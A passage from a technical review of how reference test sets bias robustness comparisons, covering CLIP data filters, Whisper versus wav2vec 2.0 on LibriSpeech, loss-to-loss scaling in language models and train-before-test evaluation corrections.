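| Random 30% | 20.5% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Most ImageNet-like images, 30% | 27.7% | 22.9% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| Best caption match, 30% | 23.1% | 18.8% | 33.2% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| InfCLIP, 30% | 34.5% | 28.6% | 39.8% | 20.4% | 18.4% |
| Random 50% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 30.1% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
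| Best caption match, 50% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 16.9% | 17.4% |

Selecting the 30% of images most similar to ImageNet, rather than a random 30%, raised ImageNet accuracy by 7.2 points but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on renditions and 1.5 on sketches. The same pattern appeared with half of CC12M and 30% of a smaller collection, CC3M. These are losses in raw accuracy, so no choice of reference can remove them. They probably occur because the filter discards drawings, since ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. The LAION-Natural experiment showed how much discarding drawings can reduce accuracy on such images.

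Two of the models have the same ImageNet accuracy, 27.7%, so any baseline based on ImageNet alone predicts the same accuracy for both under distribution shift. The model trained on the best-matching captions beat the image-filtered model by 11.5 points on renditions, 7.5 on sketches and 4.8 on ObjectNet, but only 0.3 on ImageNet-V2. Part of this lead arises because the image filter selected data close to ImageNet, which raised that model's ImageNet accuracy. This closeness does not explain the whole lead, because the image-filtered model also did worse than a model trained on a random subset.

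The caption-matching results support the theorem about filtering more strongly here than in DataComp. The model trained on the best-matching 30% was less accurate on ImageNet than the one trained on a random half, but it was about 3 points better on renditions and 1.3 points better on sketches. The filter used a CLIP model trained on DataComp data, which may have favoured clearly captioned illustrations. Ki and Chung did not count how many drawings each filter kept, so the gains could come from having more drawings in the training data.

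Choosing a filter by effective robustness can favour a less accurate model, as the InfCLIP results show. A model trained on the 10% of CC12M that InfCLIP selected scored 28.7% on ImageNet and 32.6% on renditions. A model trained on the best-matching half scored lower on ImageNet but higher on renditions, at 35.2%, so it looks more robust. But when both methods selected 30% of the data, InfCLIP was more accurate on every test set in the table. It looks less robust because its advantage was largest on ImageNet, the target it was optimising for.

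### Other filters of 2023 to 2026

Data Filtering Networks (2023) replace an ordinary CLIP model with one trained to select data. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) lists the original result for DataComp's 128-million-pair pool as 37.1% on ImageNet and 29.8% on the shifted test sets. Its reproduction, from the 119 million pairs still available, gave 36.7% and 30.3%. The original result is 0.6 points below the line for unfiltered DataComp models, and the reproduction is 0.2 points above it. A difference of less than a point between two filters in this benchmark may therefore come from which images were still online.

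Other comparisons have the same problem. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) could download only 99.6 million of the 128 million pairs, so it reran the competing filters on that smaller pool. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) used 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool. Both evaluate filters on DataComp's 38 tasks, which is a reasonable way to find generally useful data, but an average over these tasks does not separate robustness from general quality.

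MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's selection of training data. It has a version with 400 million pairs and a larger one called FullCC. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared both with a Data Filtering Networks model of the same architecture. The MetaCLIP models were generally about as vulnerable to attack as the other model, and the larger version brought little benefit. These tests used deliberate attacks and image corruptions, and in the 2020 experiments by Taori and colleagues, robustness to these was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. The results therefore don't show how MetaCLIP's data compares on sketches or ObjectNet.

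### Comparing sources on one visual factor at a time

A test set such as ObjectNet changes the background, viewpoint and object orientation together, so one cannot tell from a high score which of these a pretraining source helped with. Tu and colleagues (2024) tested such factors separately and found that models trained on LAION did better on some, while models trained on WIT did better on others. WIT here is OpenAI's private collection, not the Wikipedia dataset of the same name. The result resembles the contrast between Shutterstock and RedCaps, but for single properties of an image rather than whole test sets.

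Agarwal and colleagues compared CLIP models on their edited pictures and found that those trained on curated data such as DataComp-1B relied less on the background. They concluded that data quality affects such shortcuts as much as model size does. DataComp-1B differs from LAION in both its pool and its filter, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two helped. Gadre and colleagues separated them for overall accuracy. With LAION's filtering rules and 130 million pairs from each collection, models scored 55.3% on ImageNet with DataComp's pool and 55.7% with LAION-2B. These similar scores make the filter the more likely cause.

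## The same measurement problem in speech and language models

The bias described so far can arise wherever a reference test set matches some models' training data better than others', as happens in speech recognition and language modelling. Researchers in these fields usually report an error rate or a loss, so lower numbers are better.

### Whisper and LibriSpeech

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, is a close counterpart to CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and tested it zero-shot on existing speech datasets (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Their reference dataset was LibriSpeech, a standard collection of people reading books aloud, which many existing models had been trained on.

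The team compared the best Whisper model with wav2vec 2.0 Large, a LibriSpeech-trained model with the same error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. The table gives word error rates for some of the test sets and the average over all 13 sets other than those clean recordings.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Clean (reference) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
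| LibriSpeech Other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Tedlium (TED talks) | 10.5% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner-party conversations) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Average of 13 test sets | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

The smallest reduction was on LibriSpeech Other, which comes from the same collection as the reference. CLIP's gains were likewise smallest on ImageNet-V2.

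The matching error rates of 2.7% measure different things, because wav2vec 2.0 had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not. Radford and colleagues make the same point about comparing models with people. LibriSpeech-trained models matched or beat a human transcriber on LibriSpeech but made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. They suspected that much of this discrepancy arose because only the models had trained on LibriSpeech.

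The mismatch probably exaggerates Whisper's effective robustness. The strongest Whisper model is compared with a LibriSpeech-trained model that has the same 2.7% error rate on LibriSpeech, but the best error rate at the time was 1.4%. If Whisper had also trained on LibriSpeech, its error rate there would probably have been lower, and it would have been compared with a stronger model.

But the mismatch can't explain the whole gap. Whisper made far fewer errors on the other datasets than any LibriSpeech model the team tested, including those that beat it on LibriSpeech. Even the smallest Whisper model, with a 6.7% error rate on LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech model on the other datasets. These are raw error rates, so they don't depend on a reference, but they don't show whether Whisper handles unfamiliar speech better or was trained on more speech of these kinds from the web.

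Transcription style adds a complication that image classification lacks. A zero-shot model has not been trained on the test dataset's style, so it may write a contraction as one word where the dataset uses two, and each difference counts as an error. Radford's team standardised the text before scoring, which cut Whisper's error rate by up to half on several datasets. They developed the rules by looking for cases that unfairly penalised Whisper, and warned that the rules might therefore favour its style.

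### An open version of the comparison

*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) describes a public counterpart to Whisper, built from about a million hours of web audio. The paper still uses LibriSpeech as the in-distribution test set, although its zero-shot models were not trained on it. The second version of the largest model also had a 2.7% error rate on LibriSpeech. Its average error rate across LibriSpeech and the 13 other test sets was 12.6%, compared with 12.1% for the Whisper model in the table and 27.4% for wav2vec 2.0. Two separately collected web datasets therefore produced similar results.

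A more controlled experiment in the same paper compared models of the same design trained on equal hours of audio, either from the web data or from a mixture of academic speech datasets. The academic mixture included training portions of many of the test sets, so the team measured robustness on two without this overlap, CHiME-6 and CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers). The web-trained models made fewer errors on these. Because the design and hours were the same, this is better evidence for the benefit of web data than the matched comparison with wav2vec 2.0.

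Public speech data would also make it easier to build a second reference test set than it was for YFCC or LAION, because the recordings already have transcripts and nobody needs to infer labels from captions. But many of those transcripts are poor. When Ngo and colleagues removed those with repeated lines from the training data, average error fell from 37.2% to 22.7%. A useful test set would need more careful checking than a filter for repeated lines.

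### Pretraining data and the relation between losses

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is higher when it gives the actual text a lower probability. Researchers can measure this loss on many collections of text and use a model's loss on one collection to predict its loss on another, much as ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on sketches.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the relation between losses. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They trained models of two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, each on one of three text collections: FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They also included publicly released models. For question-answering tests, they measured the loss on the correct answer.

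The losses generally followed a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two datasets, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on those datasets that training on the given data could reach. K and κ are fitted constants. Subtracting E_x and E_y from the losses and then taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope κ, similar to the lines that logit scales produce for image models.

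The team then changed one part of training at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves. The area was 0.22 for the pretraining data, 0.01 for the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), and 0.02 each for the model's design, size, optimiser settings and context length (the amount of text it reads at once). As with image models, most training choices moved a model along its curve, while new data moved it to a different one.

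### One loss as the reference

Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted every model against its loss on FineWeb-Edu, including models trained on other data. They called this choice arbitrary because training data still had the largest effect when they used C4 loss instead. The choice doesn't change that main finding, but it can change which training data looks better.

Their published losses for four Mamba models contain an example. The last column averages the loss on five question-answering tests.

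| Training data | Parameters | Loss on the Pile | Loss on C4 | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 421 million | 2.75 | 3.70 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | 368 million | 2.83 | 3.78 | 4.93 |
| C4 | 421 million | 4.13 | 3.17 | 4.75 |
| C4 | 368 million | 4.23 | 3.25 | 4.97 |

Suppose the Pile is the reference. The smaller Pile-trained model has a Pile loss of 2.83 and an average test loss of 4.93. The larger C4-trained model has a much higher Pile loss, 4.13, so the curve for Pile-trained models predicts a test loss above 4.93. Its actual test loss is 4.75, so the model looks unusually robust.

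The result reverses when C4 is the reference. The smaller C4-trained model has a C4 loss of 3.25 and a test loss of 4.97. The larger Pile-trained model has a higher C4 loss of 3.70, so the curve predicts a test loss above 4.97, but its actual test loss is 4.70. Each dataset looks better when the other is the reference, although the two larger models' test losses differ by only 0.05.

A single loss works better as a reference when all the models share their training data. The Llama and Mamba models trained on the Pile had average test losses of 4.68 and 4.70. Those trained on FineWeb-Edu differed more, at 4.04 and 3.88, even though both had a loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar capabilities when their pretraining data has the same composition, but adds that the relation between loss and capability is not always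 predictable.

Predicting task performance from loss can also fail for other reasons. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### Giving every model the same training first

Regression on several test sets adjusts a model's score after testing. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead give each model the same task-specific fine-tuning before testing.

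They are concerned that some language models have had more training than others on the kind of task a benchmark tests. A developer might, for example, include question-and-answer exercises in the pretraining data. This differs from leaking the test, since the model need not have seen any of the test's questions. A lack of such training directly lowers the score being compared, whereas a mismatch with ImageNet makes CLIP look more robust.

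The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and controlled for the computation used in pretraining. The newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

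Every model then received the same fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support practice as the explanation. In one, researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 and 22.3 points, close to the newer models' leads. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

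The other experiment changed the format of two tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised test questions probably don't explain the lead. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from other tests removed most of it, which suggests that the training examples need to match the task but not the test's subject matter.

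### Whether equal training means equal preparation

The method assumes that earlier practice no longer matters once every model has had enough fine-tuning. The results for MMLU and GSM8K are consistent with this, but the correction was weaker on two harder tests. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. On a version of MMLU Pro cut to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The fine-tuning data may therefore have been a poor match for the original test.

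Identical training may also suit some models better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by giving only the newer models their best learning rate on MMLU, and the difference remained about half a point. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found larger differences among three model families. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, matched full fine-tuning for one family (54.4% against 53.9%) but, in the tested configuration, cut another family's accuracy by about half.

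*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning the same model on different reasoning datasets can give substantially different results. The paper replaces the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set and so would help with the many tests that come without one.

Equal training can also remove a difference that someone wants to measure. Practice on mathematical problems may be a good way to improve a model's mathematics, and anyone who uses the model as released benefits from that practice. The half-point difference on GSM8K means that the older models could catch up with the same training, which matters only to someone who intends to train them.

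### Rankings after equal training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 tests. They fine-tuned each model separately for each test, which produced 1,464 models. The average Kendall's τ between model rankings on pairs of tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

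Loss also became a better guide to test results after fine-tuning. The team measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, on text from 2025 that none of the models could have trained on. The average τ between perplexity and test rankings rose from 0.48 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. For base models, perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicted the rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78, which makes it less likely that fine-tuning itself created the agreement. For models already trained to follow instructions, this τ was only 0.51.

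More consistent rankings are not necessarily more accurate, because tests that share a bias would also agree. But a ranking that carries over to other tasks is more useful for choosing a model to adapt than one that changes with each test.

### Which correction can be used

The regression correction needs a labelled sample from each training distribution, but from the models it needs only their answers. The equal-training correction needs suitable training examples and permission to change the models, but no knowledge of the original data. It can therefore compare models such as Llama 3, which has public weights but private training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. If those companies also keep their training data private, neither correction is available.

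The two methods also require work at different stages. Shi's team had to train or collect about 100 models to fit each plane, but then only had to test another suitable model to evaluate it. Equal training needs no baseline across models, but each new model must be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, compared with about 400 hours for the tests.

Equal training would change the property under study in CLIP and Whisper. Someone who doesn't know Whisper's original training data could still fine-tune it on LibriSpeech, and this would make LibriSpeech a fairer reference. But Radford and colleagues wanted a system that works without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might also worsen Whisper's performance on other speech, as it worsened CLIP's accuracy on drawings. The comparison would then measure the robustness of the fine-tuned model, which may differ from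 that of the released model.
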